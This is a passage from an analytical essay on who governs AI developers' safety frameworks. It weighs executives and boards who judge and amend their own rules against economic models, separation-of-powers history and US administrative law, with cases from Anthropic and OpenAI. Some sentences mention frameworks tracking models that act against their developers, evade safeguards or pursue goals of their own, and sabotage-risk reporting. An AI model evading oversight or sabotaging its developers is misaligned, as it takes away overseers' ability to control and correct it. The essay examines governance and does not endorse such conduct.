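Repeated votes don't necessarily help the approvers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. That person gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point, provided voters' preferences meet a condition that holds when policies can vary in many ways.

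A simplified example shows how this can happen. Larkfield has three directors, and each cares about a different part of the framework: security, testing or outside review. Each part starts at a strength of 7. The chief executive proposes to cut security by 4 and raise the other two by 1, and two directors vote for it. She then does the same with testing, and then with outside review. Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and all three parts end at 5. These directors are shortsighted, but Ali and colleagues find that the proposer wins even when voters look ahead. A board that requires unanimity would stop her at the first vote. Many boards look for consensus in practice, so the danger is greater on a divided one.

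### What the board knows

Larkfield's directors may also not know enough to say what they want. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate, for example a board and its management, each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior learns the answer, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse.

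Suppose that in 20% of cases Larkfield's board finds out for itself what a proposed change would do, and that the executives find out in 90%. The board makes its own choice in the 20% of cases where it knows. When only the executives know, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, the board passes what they recommend. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose anything. The directors always have the final vote, but the executives effectively decide almost three-quarters of the questions.

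Superiors are more likely to approve a proposal when they have too much to supervise or when the decision is urgent. Both conditions are common at a company that releases several models a year. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to approve it. The same would be true of directors who first think about a security standard on the day they receive the amendment.

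In Aghion and Tirole's model, approval looks more automatic than it needs to be. An uninformed superior approves a proposal because, on average, she expects to gain from it. But a bad change to a safety framework can be far worse than no change, so a board that understands only this may still sensibly refuse. Aghion and Tirole also consider a version in which one project would harm the superior. She can then refuse to approve anything until she sees evidence that rules that project out, provided she can check the evidence. Larkfield's directors could likewise refuse to drop the six protections until they see the results of a simulated theft against the other fourteen.

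Close supervision also has costs. A subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects when his superior is likely to overrule him. If their goals are far enough apart, he also tells her less, because a better-informed superior overrules him more often. If a board rejects most amendments, its security staff may stop looking for better rules.

This drawback arises because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking simply improves behaviour when everybody knows what counts as misconduct, as with cheating on taxes. Judging compliance at Larkfield is mostly of that kind, since it involves counting the finished protections. Deciding what the list should contain is closer to their model and depends on the executives' knowledge and initiative. That is a reason to check compliance closely while leaving the executives plenty of room to suggest amendments.

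In another arrangement in the paper, a subordinate acts without permission and his superior can stop him later, though doing so has drawbacks for the superior. OpenAI's board is in a similar position, because it can reverse decisions but need not approve them first. If reversing an amendment would cause the directors 50 units of disruption and embarrassment, they will reverse one that does 80 units of harm but leave one that does 30. Moderately harmful amendments therefore get through even when the directors know exactly what they do.

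### Are the costs realistic?

The example assumes that an amendment costs only 20, but a company's reputation could make that cost much higher. Lohmann considers a similar puzzle, why politicians respect central banks that they created and could abolish. Her answer is that voters, investors and other governments are watching and would punish them for meddling, a punishment she calls an audience cost. Creating a public institution raises this cost because it makes violations easier for everyone to recognize. Publishing a safety framework may raise a company's audience cost in the same way.

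The penalty for breaking a rule depends heavily on the audience. A mass audience can seriously damage a politician, but it reacts crudely and rarely listens to excuses. Specialists can tell a good excuse from a bad one. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to expert observers, and its reputation did not suffer.

Suppose the experts who read Larkfield's framework can add 90 to the cost of an unsound amendment by criticising it. That amendment now costs 110, so the executives wait, and the rule holds without any approver. A sound amendment still costs 20. This would be better than an approver who makes mistakes, but the critics would have to notice the change, understand what it does to a particular model, and have enough influence to hurt the company. Lohmann warns that expert audiences may be too small to impose much of a cost.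 Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, similarly concludes that treaties and the bodies that run them can impose only limited costs on members that break their commitments. Finding out how much criticism AI developers have actually faced over amendments requires looking at real cases.

Reputation also has to protect the approver. Mihov and Sibert cite the objection that having the government punish a central bank for missing its target only moves the problem to the government, which has to want to enforce the punishment. Suppose Larkfield's executives could persuade the directors to abolish the independent approver at a cost of 30. Amending the rule would then cost another 20, for a total of 50, which is less than the average cost of 80 for asking. The approver survives only if removing it costs more than 60. A power that exists only in the framework is therefore weak if the executives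 can easily amend the framework. The Trust's power over outside reviewers at Anthropic may be weak for this reason.

Staff can also make an amendment more damaging to the company. If the head of security and her best engineers threaten to resign over the six protections, the amendment could easily hurt the company more than the delay would. Aghion and Tirole mention the right to quit and argue that the law or contracts should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. But employees often own shares and want the product to ship, so they may side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

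Executives might also simply want the rule to hold. If Larkfield's chief executive would feel regret equal to a loss of 90 at loosening it, her total loss from amending is 110, so she waits. This is probably a real restraint at some companies, and an approver would add little while it lasted. But the restraint is fragile, because she may leave or a delay may one day mean a loss of 300.

Outsiders also have trouble telling an executive who is committed to the rules from one who is only behaving well for now. Mihov and Sibert model two types of central banker, one that always votes for zero inflation and one that would like to surprise the public with inflation. The second type has a reason to imitate the first early in their term, particularly when shocks are small, because a good reputation makes a later surprise more effective. Likewise, a developer that keeps its rules through several delays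 that cost it little has shown little about what it would do if a delay were expensive.

Giving up power reveals more about an executive's intentions. Martin points out that when an institution requires members to give something up to join, others learn something about those who do. An executive who intends to keep the rule loses little by letting somebody independent approve amendments, while one who expects to amend it whenever it works against them loses a lot. Even the sincere executive loses something, since the approver will sometimes refuse a sound amendment.

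## What does separation-of-powers reasoning say about combined roles?

Long before economists modelled combined roles, political writers worried about what goes wrong when the people who make a law also carry it out. They had kings, parliaments and agencies in mind, and although some of their arguments apply to Larkfield almost unchanged, others depend on features of a state that no company has.

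### Lawmakers who also execute the law

During the English Civil War, republicans such as John Milton and Philip Hunton wanted to stop anyone from both making and executing the law, according to the Heritage Foundation's *What Separation of Powers Means for Constitutional Government*. John Locke made the best-known version of this argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). In section 143, he warned that people who hold both powers "may exempt themselves from obedience to the laws they make" and may shape the law to their own advantage in both writing and applying it.

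At Larkfield, the chief executive would exempt the company from a rule by signing a waiver, and she could amend or reinterpret the rule to the company's advantage. Locke's remedy was a legislature that meets, passes laws and then disperses, so that its members have to live under those laws and have a personal reason to make them good.

That remedy does not work for a safety framework. A bad criminal law can hurt the legislators who voted for it, but Larkfield's framework binds only Larkfield. A strict rule mostly benefits outsiders, such as a hospital that a thief might attack with a stolen model, while the company bears the delay. Living under the rule therefore gives the chief executive a reason to write it loosely. Locke's fear that rule makers will serve their private advantage applies fully to her, but she lacks the incentive he relied on to restrain them.

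Locke also wanted governments to rule by settled laws that did not vary in particular cases and that applied equally to the favourite at court and the countryman at his plough. But because lawmakers cannot foresee everything, he would let the executive act without a law, and sometimes against one, when the public good requires it. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Suppose attackers were exploiting a flaw in hospital software and only Larkfield's unreleased model could find it. Locke's reasoning would support giving the hospitals access at once, but not a general release to win back lost sales.

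Montesquieu's chapter on the English constitution in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) became the standard statement of the separation-of-powers doctrine, according to the University of Chicago Press's collection of founding documents. He defined political liberty as the peace of mind people have when they believe they are safe. He argued that nobody can have it if the same person or assembly makes and executes the laws, because people will fear tyrannical laws and tyrannical enforcement.

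This argument holds even if nobody abuses power. Larkfield's chief executive may judge every protection honestly, but outsiders cannot tell her honest judgements from convenient ones, so they have little reason to feel safe. A second person with no stake in the release could reassure them, even if that person always agreed with her.

In 1788 James Madison answered opponents of the proposed US Constitution who complained that it mixed the powers of the branches, for instance by giving the Senate a part in treaties and appointments. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers* recounts his reply that Montesquieu had never wanted a complete separation and that some checks across branches were necessary. In *Federalist* 47 Madison interpreted Montesquieu as objecting only when the same people hold the whole power of two branches. He pointed out that Britain's king could veto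 laws and that no American state kept its branches entirely apart.

Larkfield passes Madison's test because its chief executive has the whole power to judge compliance but only part of the power to amend. Anthropic passes for the same reason. OpenAI is a harder case. Its chief executive makes the final management decision on both compliance and amendments, and the only part of either power he doesn't hold is the board's power to reverse him. He holds less than the whole if the directors would use that power, but nearly all of it if they would not.

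### The king's power to waive laws

Seventeenth-century English kings claimed a dispensing power to excuse a particular person from a statute and a suspending power to stop a statute from operating for everybody. Both were waivers in the sense used here, since the text of the statute stayed the same.

James II, a Catholic who became king in 1685, used both. The Test Act of 1673 required officeholders to take Anglican communion and swear oaths that Catholics could not accept, so James gave Catholic army officers dispensations from it. In the test case of *Godden v. Hales* (1686), one such officer's coachman sued him for the reward the statute offered informers. James had already dismissed several judges who were likely to oppose him. The court found for the officer and held that the king could dispense with penal laws when necessary, and that he alone could judge when it was necessary.

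In 1687 James suspended the religious penal laws altogether, and the next year he ordered the clergy to read his declaration aloud in church. Seven bishops petitioned against the order, arguing that the declaration relied on a power Parliament had repeatedly declared illegal. The government prosecuted them for seditious libel, and a jury acquitted them. James fled the country that December.

Most people today would prefer James's policy to the laws he set aside, because it let Catholics and Protestant dissenters worship openly and hold office. Many of his opponents simply disliked Catholics. But the bishops' legal objection did not depend on whether the policy was good, since a king who could suspend these statutes could suspend any other. Larkfield's directors could likewise think a release is safe and still object to the chief executive waiving the rule on her own authority.

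According to the Quill Project, William and Mary replaced James on condition that they accept the Bill of Rights of 1689. In it, Parliament declared that suspending laws without its consent was illegal. It was more cautious about dispensations, condemning the power only "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late". It also made future dispensations from a statute void unless the statute itself allowed them.

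Larkfield's board gave its chief executive a general authority to excuse the company from its policies, which is close to what James claimed. Under the rule of 1689, she could use only the exceptions in the framework and would have to ask the board for anything else. This would be easier for a company than for a king, because directors can meet by video call the same afternoon, while James would have had to summon Parliament.

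Written exceptions do not settle who decides when they apply. OpenAI's exception for releases by less careful competitors has stated conditions, so it would satisfy the rule of 1689. But OpenAI's own leadership judges whether those conditions hold, much as James judged whether a dispensation was necessary.

### Agencies that read their own rules

Courts and scholars have argued over the same combination of roles in American government agencies. The *Harvard Law Review* note *Separating the Powers in the Administrative State* observes that Congress typically gives an executive agency the power to write rules, enforce them and judge violations all at once. The agency then has to interpret its own rules, and someone has to settle disputes with citizens who read them differently.

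In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock* (1945), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reading of its own rule unless that reading was plainly wrong or inconsistent with the rule. According to Kovvali's *Context-Specific Seminole Rock Reform* (2022), few people objected for decades. The law professor John Manning changed that with a 1996 article, *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules*.

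Manning compared this practice with Chevron deference, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of statutes until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. When Congress writes a vague statute, it hands power to somebody else, which gives it some reason to be clear. An agency that writes a vague regulation keeps the power for itself, because it will decide later what the words mean.

Reinterpreting a regulation is also less work for an agency than changing it. To make a change, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its decision, while a reinterpretation may need only a letter. Manning feared that agencies would therefore write vague regulations on purpose, and he wanted courts to give an agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

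The Supreme Court went the other way in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the case that gave the practice its present name, Auer deference. Police officers in St. Louis had claimed overtime pay, which the Labor Department's rules denied to salaried staff. Employees did not count as salaried if their pay was "subject to" cuts for poor conduct. The police manual allowed such cuts, but the police department rarely made them. The Secretary of Labor interpreted "subject to" in a brief filed in the same case, and the Court unanimously deferred to that interpretation. Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, later turned against the doctrine and complained that it encouraged agencies to write vague rules so they could do as they pleased. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the doctrine, estimates that agencies won perhaps 75 to 90% of the cases that depended on it.

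Larkfield's chief executive has the incentive that Manning described, because she both drafts and interprets the framework. If she writes that Larkfield must "meet" the Security Standard without defining the word, she can decide during a busy release week that a funded plan is enough. A precise definition would force her to go to the board.

Larkfield's directors, however, are in the position of Manning's Congress. They approve the text but do not interpret it, so every vague word they accept gives power to the chief executive. That gives them a good reason to demand definitions, if they notice what is missing. At OpenAI the same leadership approves the text and makes the final decisions under it, so no separate approver has that reason to demand definitions.

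The Court reconsidered Auer deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie*. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had won disability benefits in 2006 and wanted them backdated to his first claim in 1982. That depended on whether newly found service records were "relevant" under a Department of Veterans Affairs rule, and the department interpreted the word to exclude them. The justices kept Auer deference by five votes to four, and Chief Justice Roberts cast the deciding vote out of respect for precedent, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference* explains.

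In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court also considerably narrowed judges' deference to an agency's reading of its own rules. A judge must first try every ordinary method of reading the rule and may defer only if it is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, official and within its expertise. It must also be a considered judgement, not a "convenient litigating position" or a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one.

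These conditions would be a sensible check on Larkfield's chief executive. Her definition of "meet" would fail them if she first thought of it in the week of the release, or if the company had previously counted only finished protections. But in *Kisor* a judge applies the conditions to the agency. If the chief executive applied them to herself, they would restrain her only as much as she chose.

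Justice Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, also argued that most ambiguity is unintentional. Airport security officials who limited "liquids, gels, and aerosols" in hand luggage had not considered truffle pâté. Deciding whether the rule covers it requires knowing why liquids are dangerous, which the people who wrote the rule are likely to know. An AI developer could make the same argument about "release" or "well-defended network". Kagan said there was no real evidence that agencies write vaguely on purpose, but only three other justices joined that part of her opinion.

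### Did agencies write vaguer rules?

Walters (2019) had looked for that evidence a few months earlier in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*. He collected 1,218 major federal rules, about 19 million words, issued by 28 departments, agencies and boards from 1982 to 2016. If Manning was right, rules should have become vaguer after *Auer* made the doctrine prominent in 1997.

He used software to measure vagueness in four ways. "Legal vagueness" was the percentage of words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "feasible". "Laxity" was the percentage of permissive words, such as "may" and "should", minus the percentage of commanding ones, such as "must" and "shall". "Cognitive complexity" combined several kinds of words associated with weighing considerations. "Polysemy" measured how general the words were, so that "food" scored higher than "orange". Twelve people then rated sentences with extreme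 scores, and their ratings broadly matched the software's.

Walters estimated the trend in each measure before 1997 and checked whether it changed afterwards. He compared each agency with itself over time, because some agencies deal with vaguer subjects than others. He also allowed for the vagueness of each rule's introductory explanation and for which party held power. The last column below comes from the test with all these adjustments.

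| Measure | Average before *Auer* | Average after | Change in yearly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vagueness | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.000 |
| Laxity | −0.603 | −0.462 | −0.031 (significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | −0.208 | 0.105 | +0.074 |
| Polysemy | 4.63 | 4.40 | −0.011 |

Only the trend in laxity changed by a statistically significant amount, and it changed in the opposite direction from Manning's prediction. Average laxity is higher after 1997 because agencies' language had become more permissive each year until then, and the increase stopped. The change is small, about three words per thousand over a decade.

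He also tested whether agencies wrote more vaguely after winning cases under the doctrine. Of eight estimates of the effect of an agency's win rate, one showed a significant increase in vagueness and another a marginally significant decrease, roughly what chance could produce.

The study gives good reason to doubt that *Auer* had a large effect on major rules. It is weaker evidence on whether deference itself makes rules vague, since courts had been deferring since 1945 and Walters had no period without deference for comparison. His sample also leaves out independent agencies, such as the SEC, and consists of rules that White House officials reviewed closely. He found similar results for less important rules at three agencies, but only for 2010 to 2016.

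Walters's explanation of the result matters more for AI companies. Rule writers tend to care more about immediate problems than freedom they might want years later. Many hardly think about the doctrine, and in a survey he cites, only 53% of agency rule drafters knew it by name. Agencies also have strong reasons to be clear, since courts can strike down a rule that the agency has not justified with evidence, and a vague rule is hard to justify. Walters thinks this immediate threat outweighs any later benefit from vagueness.

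Larkfield's chief executive does not face that threat, because no court will strike down a badly justified framework. She can see without knowing any legal doctrine that she will interpret the framework herself, and she may need that freedom within months. The study is therefore less reassuring about companies than about agencies. Companies do have other reasons to be clear, since engineers need to know what to build and critics notice loose wording, so a vague framework is not necessarily vague on purpose. Anthropic's reason for moving detailed controls out of its policy was similar to Justice Kagan's reasoning, in that both concerned cases that drafters cannot foresee.

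Taking interpretation away from the drafters could also backfire. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Response to Prof. Aaron Nielson on ‘Auer Deference’*, the law professor Aaron Nielson warns that agencies might write fewer rules and decide more questions case by case if they lost Auer deference. Larkfield's executives might similarly shorten the framework if an outsider had the final say on its meaning.

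### Reasons to leave the powers together

American courts have mostly accepted agencies that combine functions. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and planned to hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He argued that no board could fairly judge a case it had investigated. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the board's members were honest and required a challenger to show that, under a "realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", combining the roles created an unacceptable risk of bias.

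The justices also named situations in which the risk of bias is too high, including when the judge has a financial interest in the outcome. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), for example, the Court had overturned a conviction by a mayor who collected a fee only when he found a defendant guilty. Wisconsin's board members had no such interest in suspending a licence. AI executives often own a large stake in the company whose release they are judging, which makes them more like the mayor. *Withrow* is therefore a weak precedent for letting them judge compliance, even though the Court approved a combination of powers in that case.

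Congress had already settled on a compromise for agencies in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide it, but agency heads are exempt and may order an investigation and later decide the resulting case. Larkfield could copy this by keeping the engineers who build a model away from the people who assess it, while the chief executive supervised both. This would make the assessors' findings more reliable, but the chief executive would still make the decision.

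*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) gives the most thorough defence of such arrangements. The Latin maxim in the title means that nobody should be judge in his own case. Vermeule calls it a half-truth, because American law violates it constantly. Legislators set their own salaries, many draw their own electoral districts, and judges rule first on requests that they step aside for bias. He argues that designers of institutions have to weigh impartiality against other goods.

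Sometimes nobody impartial is available. Any system of appeals has to end somewhere, and whoever makes the last decision judges the limits of their own power. If Larkfield's board took over the chief executive's judgements, the directors would decide how far their own authority reached, and many of them might own shares too. An independent body also depends on whoever appoints it. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the head of the state's independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. The state's supreme court soon reinstated her, but a company's outside reviewers would usually have no court that could reinstate them.

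Impartial people often know less. A judge who has heard months of evidence is well placed to rule on it because she has formed opinions along the way. People with a stake in a decision also tend to work harder at finding things out. Vermeule adds a third drawback of impartiality, the loss of independence. Delegates to the 1787 US constitutional convention debated this problem when they discussed legislators' pay. Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own salaries, but he also feared that being paid by the states would make them dependent on the states. The convention let Congress set its own pay, partly because voters would be watching.

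Expertise is a stronger reason to let executives propose amendments than to let them judge compliance, which at Larkfield mostly involves counting. Thresholds are harder to judge, and it may take an expert to say whether a model "can" break into a network. But Larkfield probably employs several people who could answer that question and whose bonuses wouldn't depend on the answer.

Vermeule would still constrain officials who judge themselves, but he suggests looking for protections that leave the decision with the informed person. One example is the two-thirds vote Congress needs to expel a member, since a bare majority might use expulsion against its rivals. Another is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays any change in legislators' pay until after the next election. Larkfield's board could similarly decide that a looser rule would apply only to models the company had not yet trained.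 The chief executive could still propose the rule, but it would not help her with the model she was waiting to release.

He also compares the problem to local tennis tournaments, where players call the balls on their own side until the final rounds because referees are expensive. This works fairly well while each player can retaliate for a bad call, but tends to break down near the end of a close match. Similarly, a company might reasonably let its executives judge routine compliance and bring in someone else when the stakes are high. Anthropic's rule on marginal-risk arguments, which brings in the board and the Trust, is a version of this.

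Sunstein and Vermeule point out that a constitutional case against Auer deference like Manning's would, if taken seriously, also condemn the combination of functions in agencies and much else in modern government. A critic of AI developers who relies on the general maxim faces the same difficulty. The better case against combined roles depends on how much the executives stand to gain, who can check them, and whether somebody else could do the job well enough.

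### Bound until amended

Officials who can change a regulation must still follow it until they change it. This legal principle limits officials without taking any power away from them. The best-known example is *United States v. Nixon* (1974).

The Attorney General had issued a regulation creating a special prosecutor to investigate the Watergate scandal. It let the prosecutor challenge President Nixon's claims that documents were privileged and protected him from dismissal except for extraordinary improprieties. When the prosecutor demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations, the president's lawyers argued that courts should not intervene in a dispute within the executive branch, which the president headed. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. The justices noted that the Attorney General could amend or revoke the regulation but had not done so, and that the executive branch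 was bound "so long as this regulation remains in force".

An earlier episode shows why the order of events matters. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the dismissal of the first special prosecutor, Archibald Cox. The Attorney General resigned rather than carry out the order, and the Solicitor General, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox without finding any extraordinary impropriety. The Justice Department revoked the regulation three days later and issued a very similar one within weeks. A federal trial court held that the dismissal was illegal because the regulation was still in force that day, and it called the brief revocation a "ruse".

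Applied to a company, the principle would require executives to follow the framework as written until those with approval power changed it. They could not act first and amend afterwards, or avoid an amendment by reading the old words in a way nobody would have accepted before. Under this principle, Anthropic should have amended the framework to settle the ambiguity about its test tasks before replacing those tasks.

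The principle would not stop Larkfield from amending its framework on Monday and releasing the model on Tuesday. It restrains government officials more because changing a rule is usually slow. An agency must normally publish its proposal, consider the comments and wait at least thirty days after publishing the final rule, and opponents can then sue. Without a similar delay, a company can comply with the principle with almost no difficulty.

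Requiring executives to amend a policy before departing from it still achieves something, because it forces them to act openly. The regulation in *Nixon* concerned the Justice Department's internal organisation, so the Attorney General could have revoked it within a day. But Cox's dismissal had caused an uproar, and revoking his successor's protection would have caused another. This is the audience cost that Lohmann described. Executives can avoid it by quietly reinterpreting a policy, but not by publishing an amendment, even hours before the release.

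### How a company differs from a state

Defenders of combined powers in government rely on checks that Larkfield lacks. Justice Kagan argued that agencies deserve deference partly because they answer to the president, who answers to voters. Larkfield's chief executive answers to directors and, through them, to whoever appoints them. The people a thief might attack with Larkfield's stolen model do not elect the chief executive, the directors or those who appoint them, and most have never bought anything from the company. On this point, a company has a weaker claim than an agency to interpret its own rules.

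The larger difference is access to courts. The Wisconsin doctor could appeal the board's decision, Kisor could challenge the department's reading, and the special prosecutor could take the president to court. Each combination of powers was tolerable partly because a judge outside it could make the final decision. When a framework is purely voluntary, an outsider who thinks Larkfield has misread it usually has nobody to appeal to. Directors can overrule the chief executive, but they share responsibility for the company's profits. Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks can reduce this difference, depending on who enforces them and how.

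Other differences make combined roles less alarming in a company. Montesquieu feared a ruler who could imprison his subjects and had nobody above him. Larkfield's chief executive cannot imprison anybody, her customers can leave, and a legislature can pass a law that overrides her framework. Outside regulation is therefore an alternative to dividing powers inside the company, one that the subjects of an absolute monarch did not have. But this argument is only as strong as the regulation, and customers' freedom to leave does not protect the victims of a cyberattack.

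A company can also give up its framework. Officials who dislike a constitutional limit ordinarily cannot repeal the constitution by themselves, but Larkfield's board could withdraw a voluntary policy at a single meeting, leaving an independent judge of compliance with nothing to judge. The directors might prefer to have no framework if they expected that judge to refuse too often, so anybody designing a division of powers has to consider whether the company would keep it. The risk is smaller where the law requires a framework, or where withdrawing one would alarm customers, staff and investors more than a six-month delay would.

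## What has happened when AI developers judged and amended their own frameworks?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their frameworks but rewritten them, and each has judged its own conduct. Nearly everything known about how executives use these powers comes from those two companies, because they publish their changes and usually give reasons.

### Anthropic's first review of itself

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. It also called for a safety margin, so that the tests would raise an alarm while a model's training was still about one-sixth the scale of a dangerous model's.

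In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules and reported four shortfalls. Two were the late tests and the replaced autonomy tasks described earlier. Its testers had also sometimes left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of many attempts. In one field, they had not designed the tests to show the sixfold margin, because they could not confidently predict it with their techniques.

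Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying because a weakly run test can miss a dangerous ability, and the main assurance that this had not happened was Anthropic's own belief that it was unlikely.

Version 2.0 of the policy, which needed the board's approval, took effect on the day of the review. For three of the four shortfalls, Anthropic brought the policy closer to what it had already done. It changed the interval to six months, clarified the wording on test tasks, and acknowledged the difficulty in the passage on the margin. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it changed its practice and left the rule alone. Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better.

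The late tests do little to justify the new interval, because a limit of a hundred days would have covered them. Anthropic's case depends on its claim that rushed tests are worse. Its teams used the three extra days to improve their methods, which is some evidence for the claim, but the review included no comparison of rushed and unrushed tests.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered any of the four shortfalls, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, focused more on the new text. It called version 2.0 a step backwards, mainly because Anthropic had replaced some precise thresholds with looser descriptions.

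### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The company rated models with their safeguards in place, so it could still release a dangerous model if the safeguards lowered its rating to medium or below. Persuasion was one of the abilities it rated, and a model would reach the top level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

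In April 2025 OpenAI judged that none of its models could yet cause severe harm in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that it was close to having models that could. Two months later it was preparing protections for a model near its High threshold in biology. This means the company rewrote its rules shortly before they began to matter. As far as outsiders know, it did not do so because the rules were delaying a particular model.

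OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on amendments, which tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others. OpenAI required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for models at its Critical level. It gave AI self-improvement its own category and paid much more attention to models that might act against their developers. But it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for research, and deleted the "low" and "medium" levels, saying that they had no practical role in the process.

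It also added the clause on lowering safeguards in response to a less careful rival. The exception is fairly demanding on paper. Besides meeting the conditions described earlier, OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm what the rival did, and it may adjust safeguards only for the type of ability concerned.

Rivals can also affect a release because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not make clear when taking that baseline into account amounts to lowering safeguards, which OpenAI has to announce. Suppose a rival has released a model that helps people break into networks. SAG could find that OpenAI's model adds little to the danger and recommend release without ever using the clause. The same group and the same executives would decide whether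 this counted as lowering safeguards.

OpenAI published a change log with its reasons and, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Fortune reported that safety experts were split, with some welcoming the clearer risk categories and the new attention to models that evade safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the text clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. This omission mattered sixteen months later, when OpenAI had to judge its first Critical model.

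OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion drew sharper disagreement. The company thought persuasion needed solutions at the level of society, and it already had rules against using its products for political manipulation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to do some of the work but found this an "entirely unpersuasive" reason to stop tracking the risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Well-informed companies can disagree about this in good faith, so a deletion like OpenAI's is weak evidence that a company acted out of convenience.

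### A footnote, eight days before it mattered

Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard sets the protections against theft that a model needs once it reaches certain thresholds. Until May 2025, it required protection against nearly every kind of thief inside the company, with an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, version 2.2 of the company's safety policy widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. After that, the standard no longer required protection against, for example, a very skilled engineer who decided on her own to copy a model's weights and sell them.

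On May 22 Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgement. They were also the people who could propose the change to the footnote, which the board approved.

Anthropic logged the change, published a marked-up comparison and called it a "minor revision". The day after the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out the order of events and called the change a quiet weakening. The obvious suspicion is that the company could not meet the old requirement in time.

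Chance is a poor explanation for the timing. Anthropic amended its policy seven times in the 980 days from September 2023 to late May 2026. If the dates had been random, an amendment would have fallen in the eight days before a given announcement about 6% of the time.

But two different explanations fit this timing. The executives may have found that the company would miss the standard and narrowed it. Or, because they were about to certify for the first time that the company met the standard, someone may have finally read every footnote closely and noticed that the old one promised protection nobody had intended or could deliver. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know whether Anthropic's security met the old footnote on May 13, and the company has not said.

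The stories also differ less than they seem to. Even in the second, the executives learned that the rule was too strict when keeping it would have delayed a model, and they settled the question within days. A security expert with no stake in the launch might have agreed with them, but she might also have asked how many employees could copy the weights and whether the company could reduce that number before the release.

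Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, before it had concluded that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold. This counts against the more cynical interpretation, because executives who only wanted to release the model could have judged that it fell short of the threshold and avoided the standard.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had not met the security standard that a model required, it had to pause training any model at least as capable until it did. This was the policy's best-known promise, and a version of it went back to 2023.

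The judgements that could trigger such rules were getting harder. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk that the model pursues goals of its own. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

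Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy, with the board's approval. As RSO, Jared Kaplan shared responsibility for the judgement on Opus 4.6 and for proposing the rewrite. He also explained the rewrite to the press.

The change clearly loosened the policy on pausing. According to Time magazine, the remaining promise was to delay development if the company's leaders thought both that Anthropic led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But the policy became stricter on reporting. The new Risk Reports cover all the models Anthropic has released, whether or not they cross a threshold, so Anthropic now had a duty for Opus 4.6 similar to the one it had narrowly avoided.

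Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show that a model was either dangerous or safe, so its thresholds did not give a clear signal. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023. It also thought that no company could build some of the protections future models would need, especially against theft by states, without outside help. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Kaplan told Time that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

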